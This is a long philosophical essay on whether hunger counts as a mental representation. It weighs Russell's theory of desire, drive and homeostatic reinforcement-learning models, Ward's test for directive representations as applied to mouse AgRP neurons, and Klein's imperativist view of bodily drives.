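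Baumann suggests a repair that stays closer to Russell. A desire can cease, as when I give up on having spaghetti today. It can also be satisfied, meaning that the animal is pleased or relieved, or fulfilled, meaning that what the animal wanted has come about. The punch makes the desire cease without satisfying it. Baumann adds that the relief has to come from behaviour that the discomfort caused, so a drug someone slips into my coffee does not count either.

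This deals with the punch, but not with every case like it. Suppose a hungry man searches the kitchen cupboards and swallows a pleasant syrup that happens to kill his appetite. His discomfort caused the search, the search led to the relief, and he enjoyed it. But he was not looking for an appetite suppressant. One could insist that the relief come about in the right way, but it is hard to say what that way is without mentioning food.

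As a last repair, we might say that hunger is for whatever has strengthened the animal's behaviour in the past. Russell already accepts the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. His example is a hungry cat in a cage, which rushes about until it happens to lift the latch and reaches the food outside. After a few days it goes straight to the latch. This repair would exclude the punch, because people who have been punched don't go back for another.

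Baumann thinks that this would bring in a good deal of content, because no learned behaviour seems conceivable without some learned representation of the environment. That claim is too strong, because on Thorndike's law the latch simply comes to trigger the lifting, and the cat need not expect any fish. If the cat does expect fish, Baumann is right and we return to the common-sense view. Either way, the repair does not cover first hunger, which comes before any success.

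Wittgenstein also had a deeper complaint, which none of these repairs answers. We can say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", and on Russell's theory that should make no sense. For Wittgenstein, a wish for an apple is a wish for an apple whatever happens later. Hunger, as Russell says, requires only food in general, so a hungry man who eats the pear has not got the wrong thing. The complaint is therefore strong against Russell's theory of desire as a whole but weaker against his theory of hunger. Baumann considers limiting the theory to basic drives and finds that uninteresting, since Russell wanted to explain all desires, but the limited theory is the one that matters for whether hunger is an idea. It still needs a way to exclude the punch, and also illness, which can take away the appetite for weeks.

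### Drive as a quantity

Hunger also comes in degrees, which psychologists after Russell tried to measure. The American psychologist Clark Hull made drive strength central to his theory of behaviour in the 1940s. Anselme and Robinson, in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (2015), count him among those who thought drives supply energy. On this view, a period without food creates a need, the need activates a drive, the drive powers behaviour, and eating returns the animal to rest.

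Hull calculated an animal's tendency to act on a habit by multiplying the habit's strength by the animal's drive. If a rat has a strong habit of turning left in a maze and a weak habit of turning right, doubling its drive doubles both tendencies, and the rat is still more likely to turn left. The drive itself does not specify a direction. Hull also held that each need produces its own internal stimuli, so a rat can learn to go left when hungry and right when thirsty. But such a stimulus can set off a habit as a buzzer would, and it need not stand for food to do so.

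The modern version comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a program learns which actions bring reward. That theory does not explain why anything is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that drive is the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point. In their model, an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance.

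For a single variable, such as an energy level, the simplest form is:

- drive = |set point − level|
- reward = drive before − drive after

If the set point is 100 and a meal adds 15, an animal at level 80 has a drive of 20. The meal takes it to 95, where its drive is 5, so the reward is 15. An animal at 98 has a drive of 2. The same meal takes it to 113 and raises its drive to 13, so the reward is −11 and the meal is a punishment.

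In this simple form, the meal is also worth 15 to an animal at level 60, although food should be worth more to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula corrects this by raising each regulated variable's deviation to a power *n*, adding the results, and taking the *m*-th root of the total, where *n* > *m* > 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation, so the meal is worth 400 − 25 = 375 at level 80 and 1,600 − 625 = 975 at level 60.

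The example can be reconciled with the finding that an acute deficit rarely starts a meal, because an animal at 98 can benefit from eating even though the meal first takes it further from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which maximises its reward over time, giving less weight to later rewards, minimises its deviations over time, weighted in the same way. Suppose the animal at 98 has no other chance to eat and will lose 13 units in each of the next two periods. If it eats, it will be 13, then 0, then 13 units away from the set point. If it does not eat, it will be 2, then 15, then 28 units away. So it does better to eat now, unless it cares very little about the future. It can learn to do so from past rewards and punishments, without picturing the coming shortage.

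An animal at level 120, which has eaten too much, also has a drive of 20, so the number alone does not distinguish an animal that should eat from one that should stop. Nor does it distinguish hunger from thirst or cold in the general formula. A nutrient drip that added 15 units would earn the same reward as the meal. If a brain state has the function of tracking this distance, it might represent how far the body is from where it ought to be. That content would be about the animal's own body rather than food, and the animal would have to get its information about food from somewhere else.

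Keramati and Gutkin's model includes something that looks more like information about food. They suggest that an animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how a mouthful will affect its body, because it cannot wait for digestion to find out. The estimate can be wrong. For example, saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, and an animal that treats it as nourishing has apparently made a mistake about what is in its mouth. If there is a representation of food anywhere in the model, it is in this estimate and not in the drive.

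### From drive reduction to incentives

Drive-reduction theories held that hunger is unpleasant and that food is rewarding because it takes the unpleasantness away. This idea dominated psychology until about the 1970s, and Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes how most psychologists came to abandon it. He thinks the most compelling evidence against it came from electrodes in the brains of rats, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus. Rats worked eagerly to switch the current on, but when experimenters switched it on for them, the same current often made them start eating. If reward were a fall in drive, a rewarding current should have stopped them from eating.

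The rats' behavior also depended on what was in the cage. Anselme and Robinson cite an experiment in which the current made a rat eat when food was available. When the experimenters replaced the food with a water spout, the rat began to drink after a few days, and it kept drinking when the food came back. Anselme and Robinson take this as evidence against separate drives for separate needs. The result fits rather well with Hull's idea of an undirected energy.

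Other experiments reduced the need without letting the animal taste anything. In some studies, hungry rats did not press a bar that sent nutrients straight into their stomachs, though they learned to press it when they also got a taste of saccharin. When rats did work for nutrients in the stomach alone, they earned only about 30 per cent of the calories they normally ate. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. On the simple set-point model, each of those meals should have been a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin's use of taste can explain why food in the mouth matters so much, but it does not obviously explain why the dogs kept eating.

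Berridge reports that rats typically do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry. This result bears most directly on Russell's account because, if the discomfort of hunger is what makes animals eat, such a place might bring the hunger back and make them eat more. However, a signal that has accompanied food while a rat was hungry does make it eat later, even when it is no longer hungry.

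Incentive theories explain this by the attraction of food, whereas drive theories treated hunger as a force that pushes the animal to act. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a signal for food takes on some of the food's attraction. As Anselme and Robinson point out, this did not explain why the signal should matter less to an animal that has just eaten. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the state of the body raises or lowers the attraction. On this view, hunger works mostly by changing how attractive food is. For example, the smell of roast chicken is delicious before dinner but may be unappealing afterwards.

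Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, still define reward as a fall in drive, an idea they trace to Hull. Researchers also disagree about a group of neurons in the hypothalamus whose activity makes mice eat. In one study, according to Berridge, mice avoided a flavour they had tasted while these neurons were active, which suggests that the hunger was unpleasant. In another, mice worked to turn the neurons on. Berridge accepts that intense hunger can be unpleasant, but doubts that animals usually eat to escape it.

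If that is right, Russell was wrong to say that hunger pushes and does not pull. But the hungry animal still need not have an idea of food. Russell was denying that an imagined future draws the animal on, and in incentive theories the animal is usually drawn by something it can smell or see now, or by a signal it has learned. Berridge suggests that a vivid image of food may be enough to trigger wanting in people, whereas other animals would need an actual cue.

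## When a state that moves an animal counts as a representation

Hunger makes food more attractive to an animal and keeps the animal looking for it, but those effects alone don't make hunger a representation. A thorn in a dog's paw also changes what the dog does, and the thorn isn't about anything. If hunger represents food, eating, or a shortage of energy, it must do something that the thorn does not.

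The philosopher William Ramsey calls the demand to say what makes a state work as a representation the job description challenge. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he separates this question from the question of what gives the state its particular content. People who argue over whether hunger means "eat" or "energy is low" have usually gone straight to the second question. Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) explains that Ramsey wants an answer that fits ordinary representations, such as maps and traffic signs, but is strict enough to exclude some things.

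Ramsey thinks scientists are often too quick to call something a representation. They find a cell that fires reliably when something is present and say the cell represents that thing. But the immune system responds reliably to infections, and nobody supposes its job is to represent them. Some brain cells respond to ghrelin in much the same way, so by Ramsey's standard their response does not make them represent an empty stomach. Ward mentions several philosophers who find this standard too strict, including Robert Rupert, who argues that detectors do represent when they are part of a cognitive system. By Rupert's standard, a mouse's hunger cells would count as representing, but only if we had already decided that the mouse has a cognitive system.

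We can also state the same demand in terms of explanation. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's field and point the cell downwards, towards the oxygen-poor water it needs. In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones conclude that the magnets don't represent anything. They argue that the magnets, the field and the cell's flagella already explain where it swims, and that no serious scientific dispute depends on whether the magnets represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety.

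A mechanical explanation of a state doesn't rule out its having content. Hunger presumably has a mechanical explanation, which runs from hormones through nerve cells to muscles. But a woman who reads "butter" on a shopping list certainly represents butter, and there is presumably a mechanical explanation of her reading too. We should attribute content to a state only if the content explains something that would otherwise look like a coincidence, such as why a hungry animal's very different movements all tend to end in a meal.

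### What hunger evolved to do

Drives quite easily count as representations under Ruth Millikan's theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She defines a biological trait's function as whatever earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it still exists. A trait can therefore have a function that it almost never performs. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today.

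For Millikan, a representation stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it, and the two mechanisms evolved to work together. The content of a directive representation is the result it is supposed to make the using mechanism bring about. The content of a descriptive representation is the condition that must hold for the using mechanism to do its job in the normal way.

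Hunger fits this pattern well, because cells that respond to the body's condition produce it and the systems that control searching for food and eating use it. In the evolutionary repair to Russell's account, hunger already had the function of making an animal eat. On Millikan's theory, that function gives hunger directive content, something like "eat", even if the animal doesn't eat.

It is harder to say which result hunger is for. In the animal's ancestors, hunger led to swallowing food, which led to a full stomach, restored energy and, eventually, offspring. An animal that fills up on saccharin solution has swallowed something sweet but gained no energy. Whether it has satisfied its hunger depends on which of these results hunger represents, and philosophers who share Millikan's general approach disagree about how to choose.

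The theory may also count too many states as representations. Nerve cells in the spinal cord make muscles contract, and nerve and muscle evolved to work together, so on this theory each burst of firing seems to be a command to contract. Besides a function, Millikan requires that changes in the representation correspond, by some rule, to changes in what it represents, as the direction of a honeybee's dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar. But faster firing goes with a stronger contraction, so this requirement does not obviously exclude the spinal cell.

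### Burge's threshold

Tyler Burge requires much more of a representation in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). When a friend walks away down the street, her image on your retina shrinks, but you see her as staying the same size. Burge calls abilities like this perceptual constancies. They let an animal represent a thing in the world as the same even when the stimulation of its receptors changes a good deal. He thinks an animal without them only registers information, meaning that its states vary usefully with some condition but don't represent it.

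Ward notes that Burge does not offer constancy as an independent test, because defining a constancy already requires the notion of perception. He also expects borderline cases.

Hunger probably falls below this threshold. Ghrelin, leptin and the time of day all affect it, but combining several signals does not amount to a constancy. For that, hunger would have to register the body's energy as unchanged when the hormones that usually go with it changed. The volunteers who received ghrelin ate more, although their reserves had hardly altered. This isn't decisive, since vision has constancies and is still subject to illusions, but it gives no sign of the correction that a constancy would involve. Burge is also concerned with how animals come to represent a world beyond themselves, whereas hunger depends largely on the condition of the animal's own body.

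He would also reject the easier appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours what is useful, and a state can be useful without being accurate. Ghrelin can rise before lunch in someone who isn't short of energy and still be working properly. If hunger represented energy as low, it would often be false even when it was working as it should. Millikan can answer that this only shows "energy is low" to be the wrong content, but she then has to find a better one in biology.

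But Burge's threshold concerns perception, and Ward argues that it does not apply to states whose role is to direct behaviour. Similarly, a shopping list is meant to guide purchases, so we don't judge it by how accurately it depicts the groceries. A mouse that recognises a food pellet from near and far may well meet Burge's standard in seeing it, even if its hunger represents nothing or represents something in another way. Burge believes that simple organisms can act, in a primitive sense, without representing anything, so he can accept that a hungry animal without perception acts in this sense.

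### Directed at food, without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think it is a mistake to look for content in simple minds. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that nature supplies only correlations, like the one between tree rings and years, and that correlation is not content. They accept that natural selection can explain why a frog's tongue shoots out at flies, and that it makes sense to say the frog is after flies. But they deny that it follows that the frog has a state that represents them as flies, or as food, and could be true or false. They think content comes only with shared practices such as language.

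On this view, a newborn's hunger can be directed at milk even though nothing in the baby can represent the world correctly or incorrectly. The woman planning tomorrow's dinner, by contrast, has beliefs that can be false.

This view is attractive for first hunger, and it explains why people describe a baby as looking for something. But Hutto and Myin's argument works best against descriptive content. A command needs only a satisfaction condition, and if the baby's hunger is directed at milk, getting milk looks like one. They can reply that failing to achieve a function is different from leaving a command unsatisfied. That seems right about a heart that stops beating, which has failed at its function without leaving any command unsatisfied. Whether it is also right about hunger depends on whether hunger and hearts differ in a relevant way.

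### Ward: triggers and directive representations

Ward looks for this difference in how a state brings about its results. She observes that Ramsey and most of his critics discuss states that carry information about the world and say little about states that shape what a system does. She calls the second kind directive states, whether or not they represent anything. In her view, desires and intentions are directive states that do represent. She mentions biological drives only in passing, among the directive states whose status as representations is less clear.

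Ward uses the word "trigger" for a directive state that reliably produces one specific behaviour. She borrows the example of the heart from Carolyn Price's *Functions in Mind* (2001). The heart's contractions move the blood, and the blood distributes oxygen and nutrients, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to distribute them. Similarly, Ward holds that the firing of the nerve cell in the spinal cord causes a muscle to contract but does not represent the command "contract". In both cases, a short causal explanation fully accounts for the effect.

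A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, can lead a monkey to grasp things. The same state leads to different finger and arm movements depending on whether the hand starts open or closed, whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped, and whether a finger is injured, but the monkey still gets hold of the object. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. The content of her intention explains why these different movements all end with the ingredient in the kitchen, which would look like luck if we described only the movements.

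Ward therefore holds that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes "a specific causal contribution" to an outcome in a way that is decouplable from any particular behaviour. *Decouplable* means that the state could produce the outcome through different behaviours, even if it never has. For example, a brain state that has always led to the same grasp would qualify if it would produce a different grasp after the loss of a finger.

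*Specific* means, roughly, that fine changes in the state lead to fine changes in the outcome. This excludes background conditions. For example, parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they do the same during many other actions, so they do not represent "throw the ball".

Her account also has to fit familiar directive signs. A flashing yellow light at a crossroads means that drivers should be careful, and they can comply by slowing down, listening for other cars or resting a foot on the brake. So the light counts as a representation, at least loosely.

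### Price, and how finely to divide behaviour

Price also requires content to contribute to explanations, but in her view it does so by showing why a behaviour was appropriate. Somebody who raises an arm may be waving or shading her eyes, so to say what the movement was for, we have to mention the goal she had on that occasion. The movement of the blood, however, always has the same function, so we do not need to credit the heart with a goal.

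Ward finds two versions of this idea in Price's book. In one, representations control a movement if it serves different functions at different times, almost regardless of what happens inside the organism. A bacterium's flagellum moves it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, so this version implies that representations control the flagellum, however simple the cell is. Ward thinks this implication cannot be right.

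Price's more demanding version also requires different internal states to produce the movement when it serves different functions. Depending on the wind, a honeybee might make the same flight movement on its way to either of two patches of flowers, but a different dance would have sent it to each. Ward also counts the dances as representations, but for nearly the opposite reason. One dance can lead to many different flights, each suited to the wind, that end at the same place.

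Price and Ward disagree about an animal that navigates back to its birthplace to mate. For Price, the animal doesn't need to represent a goal, because the navigation always has the same function. For Ward, it may need to if a single state makes it swim in water and fly in air.

Price's idea has an odd consequence for hunger. Hunger would need content to explain why a mouse runs across its cage, since the mouse may also run because it is frightened, but not to explain why it chews, since chewing almost always serves to feed it. Ward can treat the running and the chewing as parts of one performance with one outcome, which seems closer to how hunger works and gives her account an advantage here.

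Her account has its own difficulty, which she discusses at some length, because whether a state can work through different behaviours depends on what we count as different. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. The spinal nerve cell meets its muscle at many points and could make it contract by releasing its chemical at some of them and not others. If these are different behaviours, then on her account the heart and the nerve cell represent after all.

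Ward sketches two replies. The first is that how finely to divide behaviour depends on what we want to explain, and physiologists rarely care which junctions released the chemical. But then whether a state represents anything would depend on the interests of the scientist studying it. The second is that two behaviours differ only if the mechanism that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this reply needs more work and may be circular. She also points out that Burge has the same problem, because one can always treat an object seen from a millimetre further away as a new stimulus.

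Another objection comes from the theory of signalling, in which a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. Several philosophers hold that the more tightly a signal is tied to one response, the more it is like a command. Ward seems to hold the reverse. She replies that these philosophers assume the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. If being tightly tied to one response were enough to make something a command, every heartbeat would be a command. The two views may also be compatible, since a command can be tied closely to an outcome and loosely to the movements that achieve it.

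Ward accepts that her test would disqualify many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe. She regards this as a merit because she thinks scientists use the word "represent" too freely.

### The hunger neurons of the mouse

We can try these tests on AgRP neurons, a small group of brain cells at the base of the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. They become more active when a mouse goes without food, and ghrelin also activates them. *Deconstruction of a neural circuit for hunger* (Atasoy, Betley and colleagues, 2012) describes them as sensory neurons that monitor the inside of the body.

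*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein and activated them by shining light inside the brains of living mice. Activating only 800 neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The response grew with the number of neurons, the frequency of the light pulses and the length of the stimulation. The mice ate rather than drank, and they did so the first time, without training. According to AOCS's *How to control eating behavior--in mice* (2011), a magazine report on the work, the mice ate about twenty times as much in an hour as controls.

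Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, activated the cells with a drug that acted only on receptors they had added to them. They used mice that had eaten freely, at a time of day when mice normally eat little. In the first half hour the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls. What the same activation did in other settings matters more for Ward's test:

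- When the experimenters took the food away, the mice became intensely active for hours. They often visited the parts of the cage where food normally was, and dug vigorously. When food was present, the same four mice showed no such increase in activity.
- When the mice had to poke their noses into a hole for each pellet, and each pellet cost three more pokes than the last, they kept going about as long as mice that had fasted for 24 hours. They had learned to earn pellets this way beforehand, without the drug.

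None of this shows what the neurons do in an ordinary meal. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured their activity in hungry mice, using a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active and an optical fibre to record the glow. Activity began to fall the moment a pellet appeared, and on average 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite. The researchers had expected a gradual fall as the mice ate. Five minutes after the pellet arrived, the signal in mice that had fasted overnight was down 37 per cent.

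A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet did not have this effect. Ordinary food did not have it either in mice that had eaten freely, although peanut butter lowered the signal in those mice by 24 per cent. In hungry mice, peanut butter that they could see and smell but not reach lowered the signal by 39 per cent after two minutes. When they could only smell it, the signal was down 12 per cent after one minute, but the drop had disappeared after eight. If the experimenters removed a pellet soon after presenting it, the signal recovered, but far more slowly than it had fallen.

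The mouse's energy reserves are as low just after it sees the pellet as just before, so these neurons do not simply track its current reserves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cells' activity reflects the expected effect of a meal, given how rich the food is and whether the mouse can get it. They think the drop in activity serves to stop the animal foraging once it has found food.

This leaves unexplained how neurons that fall quiet before a meal can make a mouse eat it. A year later, much of the same team stimulated the neurons first and provided food only afterwards (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*). Well-fed mice received an hour of light stimulation with no food in the cage. When the light went off and food arrived, they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation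 raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Waiting half an hour after stimulation to provide food reduced the effect only modestly. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traces this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that the neurons release.

According to the AOCS report, the mice in the first light experiment stopped eating as soon as the light went out, which seems to conflict with this. But those mice had been eating throughout and may have been full.

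The dispute Berridge describes over whether hunger is unpleasant concerns these same neurons. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons and learned to avoid what had been paired with it. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that fed mice ate more in a particular place while experimenters activated the neurons there, but did not eat more there once the activation stopped. Chen and colleagues, however, concluded in 2016 that the neurons' activity is positively reinforcing.

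### Which tests the neurons pass

AgRP neurons respond to ghrelin and fasting, but Ramsey would count that as mere detection. They do better on Millikan's theory. They turn a lack of food into searching and eating, so they very probably evolved to get animals fed, and other cells receive their signal. Atasoy and colleagues found that stimulating the neurons' fibres in one nearby part of the hypothalamus made mice eat about as much as stimulating the neurons themselves. The extra eating disappeared when they kept the receiving cells there active, so that the AgRP neurons could not quieten them, but they tested this in only three mice.

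By Burge's standard, there is no good evidence that the neurons represent anything. Their response to food depends on the mouse recognising it by smell or sight, and that recognition may involve constancies. But then the mouse's perception would meet the standard, and the neurons would only receive the result. Hutto and Myin could accept all these experiments and say that the neurons help direct the mouse at food without having any content.

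Ward does not discuss AgRP neurons, but they seem to pass her test. Activating them leads a mouse to eat when there is food, to search and dig when there is none, and to poke its nose into a hole when that delivers a pellet. All of these are ways of getting fed. The neurons' contribution is also specific, since the mice ate more when more neurons were active and did not start drinking instead. Hull's general drive would fail this part of the test because it strengthens every habit alike.

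One could still doubt how much the content explains. Suppose that the neurons only strengthen the mouse's existing responses to food and to the places and levers connected with it. An empty feeding corner would then set off digging, and a hole that has produced pellets would set off nose-poking. The mouse's behaviour in each setting would tend to get it fed, but only because evolution or past rewards had already linked that setting to a useful response. The monkey's grasp is more impressive, because its movements adjust to an awkward object on the spot. A better test for hunger would be to block a stimulated mouse's usual way to its food and see whether the mouse finds another that it has never used for food. The nose-poking experiment didn't test this, because the mice had practised the response for five days.

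It is also unclear which state would be the representation. The neurons are most active while a hungry mouse has no food, and have largely gone quiet by the time it eats. If the representation is their firing, its content looks more like "find food" than "eat". If it is the longer-lasting change the firing leaves behind, "eat" fits better, but then the neurons only set up the command.

The avoidance experiments suggest a third possibility, that the outcome is an end to the activity. Eating, finding food and avoiding certain places would then all be ways of getting rid of something unpleasant, much as Russell thought. The 2016 results count against this, because the mice ate heartily and pressed levers for food after the stimulation had stopped, when there was no activity left to escape. Some unpleasant after-effect might have lasted, but nobody has shown that it did.

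### The thermostat again

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact and turns on the boiler. By Ramsey's standard, the strip only detects cold and passes on the effect. It has no perceptual constancies, and its function comes from its designers. Schroeter and colleagues require a representation to have accuracy conditions in its own right, not because someone interprets it that way, and the strip would have trouble meeting this requirement. If AgRP neurons represent anything, their content does not come from a designer or user.

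The strip also fails Ward's test, because it can warm the room only by closing the contact. She reaches the same conclusion about the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The angle of the arms controls the valve, but only through one set of linked parts, so in her view the angle does not represent how far the valve should open.

A more elaborate heating system could pass. One signal, "warm the living room", might go to a controller that runs the boiler on a cold night, switches to a heat pump when electricity is cheap, and opens the blinds when the sun is out. If one method fails, the controller uses another. The signal brings about the same outcome through different behaviours, and finer adjustments to it produce finer changes in temperature. It is at least as flexible as the neurons of a mouse that has learned to poke its nose into a hole.

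This is not a problem for Ward, since she already counts traffic lights and blueprints as representations, but it means that passing her test does not by itself show that an animal thinks. The AgRP neurons differ from the heating signal mainly in having an evolved function and no designer. That difference matters to Millikan but not to Burge, who requires a constancy, which neither the neurons nor the controller has.

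## Whether hunger and aversion report, command or evaluate

If hunger represents something, as Ward's test suggests it may, it might report something, command something or do both. An unpleasant pang might also represent something as bad.

Philosophers developed most of these positions to explain pain. Kononova argues that we should test them on all the states she calls homeostatic drives, which include nausea, breathlessness and fatigue as well as hunger. In her view, we feel all of these states as bodily sensations, as pleasant or unpleasant, and as urges, and they all function to promote behaviour that keeps the body's condition stable. So a theory of pain should also work for hunger, but some of the arguments below work for only one of them.

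### "Energy is low"

On the descriptive view, hunger represents the body as short of energy. Kononova thinks the main argument for this view is how people use their drives. For example, a free diver decides when to surface by how breathless she feels. Kononova also cites a 1998 study in which lay people and health professionals were equally inclined to treat hunger as an objective sign of depleted energy.

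The view also explains much about how drives feel. A slight urge to urinate represents the bladder as partly full, and a strong one represents it as nearly full. The pain of a burn differs from the pain of a pulled muscle because the two represent different kinds of damage.

But people can treat something as evidence even if it isn't a report. If I ask you to open the window, you can work out that it is shut, though I only wanted you to open it. Kononova uses this example to explain how a defender of the command view would answer the argument from use, and it seems a good answer.

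Matthen criticises the philosopher Dennis Stampe's view that hunger and thirst represent bodily needs. He objects that hunger often comes before any shortage, so if hunger means that energy is low, the usual hunger before lunch is often false.

Such errors do not worry Kononova much. Pain often occurs without damage, but she argues that a system that raises too many alarms can still be useful, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed injury. She adds that people are very bad at perceiving their own heartbeat, yet nobody denies that the sensation of a heartbeat is about the heart.

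She also suggests that a drive might represent a coming change instead of a present one. Thirst begins after eating but before the body is dehydrated, and it ends before the water has restored fluid balance. If so, hunger before lunch could be a correct forecast.

The forecast reading fits the hunger neurons that quieten when a mouse sees a pellet, since a meal is coming. It fits the fasting volunteers less well, because their ghrelin fell after each usual mealtime while the shortage ahead of them grew. This does not refute the forecast reading, since ghrelin is only one influence on hunger, but a defender would have to explain why one of the main hunger signals fell when, on that reading, it should have risen.

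The other objection to the descriptive view is that a report alone doesn't motivate anyone to act. I can read on a screen that my blood sugar is low and feel no urge to eat. A defender can answer that the report goes to the system that makes our decisions, which then produces a motivation to eat.

Kononova thinks this gets the motivation wrong. My desire to visit Paris weakens when I see the hotel prices, but my hunger does not when I remember that I need to lose weight. People with the disorder pica crave things such as chalk, clay or soap even though they know these are not food. So the urge does not seem to come from a system that takes account of everything the person knows.

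These examples show that the urge is stubborn, but not that it is part of what hunger represents, because a separate and equally stubborn system could turn reports about the body into urges. Kononova admits this is possible, but replies that the drive would then contain more than a report. She seems right about this, because if hunger is the drive to eat, a state that merely represented low energy would be at most one of its causes.

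### "Eat"

Colin Klein holds that hunger, thirst, itch and pain are purely commands. In *Imperativism* (Klein, 2015), a series of blog posts about his book *What the Body Commands*, he says that he, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez arrived at similar ideas independently, but that he is the only one of the three who thinks pain has no descriptive content.

He gives the content of a pain the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a part of the body, E is a kind of action, and P ranks the command against others. For a sprained ankle, B is the ankle, E is bearing weight, and P is higher the more the ankle hurts. Hunger involves no body part to protect, so its command is just to eat, with a higher priority the more intense the hunger is.

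Klein's main argument is that the causes of a drive vary much more than the behaviour it leads to. Kononova quotes his account of hunger: "What causes hunger? Needing to eat." Breathlessness comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide, not a lack of oxygen. We can learn this only from a textbook, but breathing is the right response whether or not we know the cause.

The argument seems stronger for hunger than for pain. The time of day, a hormone and a long fast can all make a person hungry, and in each case the person eats.

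Bain (2017), in his review of *What the Body Commands*, sets out a second argument, based on how much choice a drive leaves us. A reflex leaves us no choice, while a desire can leave open whether to act at all. Hunger, according to Klein, falls between them, because we can choose when and what to eat but cannot refuse indefinitely. An order limits choice in the same way. When two people are carrying a sofa and one is about to hit the wall, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a description of the wall.

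Commands can mislead without being false. Klein's example is "Close the door!" in a room with no door. The order presupposes that there is a door but does not state it. He thinks pain in an amputated hand presupposes in the same way that the hand is still there. Likewise, the extra hunger of the volunteers given ghrelin may have presupposed that their bodies had some use for the food.

Kononova replies that drives match behaviours no better than they match causes. Mild nausea puts us off food, while severe nausea makes us vomit. Fatigue and sleepiness both make us rest, yet they feel different. People in pain rub the sore place, swear, or take a tablet. This is a serious problem for a single theory of all drives, but less serious for a theory of hunger alone, because the mice with stimulated hunger neurons showed that an animal can carry out one command to eat in many ways.

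Kononova also argues that the view of hunger as a command to eat cannot explain where people feel it. Some feel it in the belly, and others feel weak or light-headed. Klein answers that hunger has no location and that people confuse it with the stomach cramps that go with it. Kononova thinks this leaves out something important. She cites an experiment in which people drank more, and for longer, when they had rolls of cotton wool in their mouths, which made the mouth feel drier.

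But she also cites an experiment in which a drug dehydrated rats without reducing their saliva, and the rats still drank as thirsty rats do. So a dry mouth can increase drinking without being part of thirst. Matthen agrees with Klein about hunger. He points out that hunger at an ordinary mealtime usually comes with no sensation in the stomach, and thinks we recognise a pang *as* a hunger pang only because we already want to eat. Some people also report no abdominal sensations at all before a meal, which supports Klein and Matthen. The evidence therefore favours Klein, at least on location.

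### Why anyone should obey

A command does not by itself motivate the person who receives it. In Bain's example, which Kononova quotes, a five-year-old orders a parent to go to bed without dinner. The parent fully understands the order but feels no urge to obey.

Klein answers that we accept the body as an authority. He draws on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, for whom accepting an authority means taking its commands as reasons to act without weighing each one. A soldier who accepts an officer's authority does not ask whether an order is a good idea. Klein thinks we accept the body's authority because we care about our bodies, and that this care is innate and very hard to give up.

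A reader of the blog objected that pain seems less like an order to jump out of a plane than like a push. An order no longer moves a soldier once he concludes that it is illegal or that the officer is drunk. But someone running from a wolf on a hurt ankle goes on limping, even when he is certain that he ought to ignore the pain.

In a later *Imperativism* post and his reply to this comment, Klein says that we didn't come to accept the body's authority by reasoning, so we shouldn't expect to reason our way out of it. Acceptance rests on a care for the body that comes before reflection. This explains why the limp persists, but it makes acceptance much less like a soldier's acceptance of an officer's authority.

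Bain puts the same point as a dilemma. If accepting the body's authority just means being disposed to do what it commands, that acceptance does not explain why we obey. If it means taking the commands as reasons, the theory may not be able to explain why pain motivates babies and animals.

Matthen raises a similar objection about hunger. When his dog is hungry and not distracted, it eats what is in its bowl. It doesn't know that eating will restore its energy or even make it less hungry. Hunger is enough to make it eat, so Matthen sees no need for a further premise about who has authority over whom. A newborn looking for the breast would be an even clearer case.

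Kononova doubts that adults have the attitude Klein describes. Adults often say that they feel hungry but don't need to eat, and they drink coffee to suppress hunger and tiredness. Over a lifetime, most people get plenty of evidence that their urges can be wrong. If urges moved us because we accept them, people with years of unexplained pain should have learned not to be moved by it, and there is no sign that they have.

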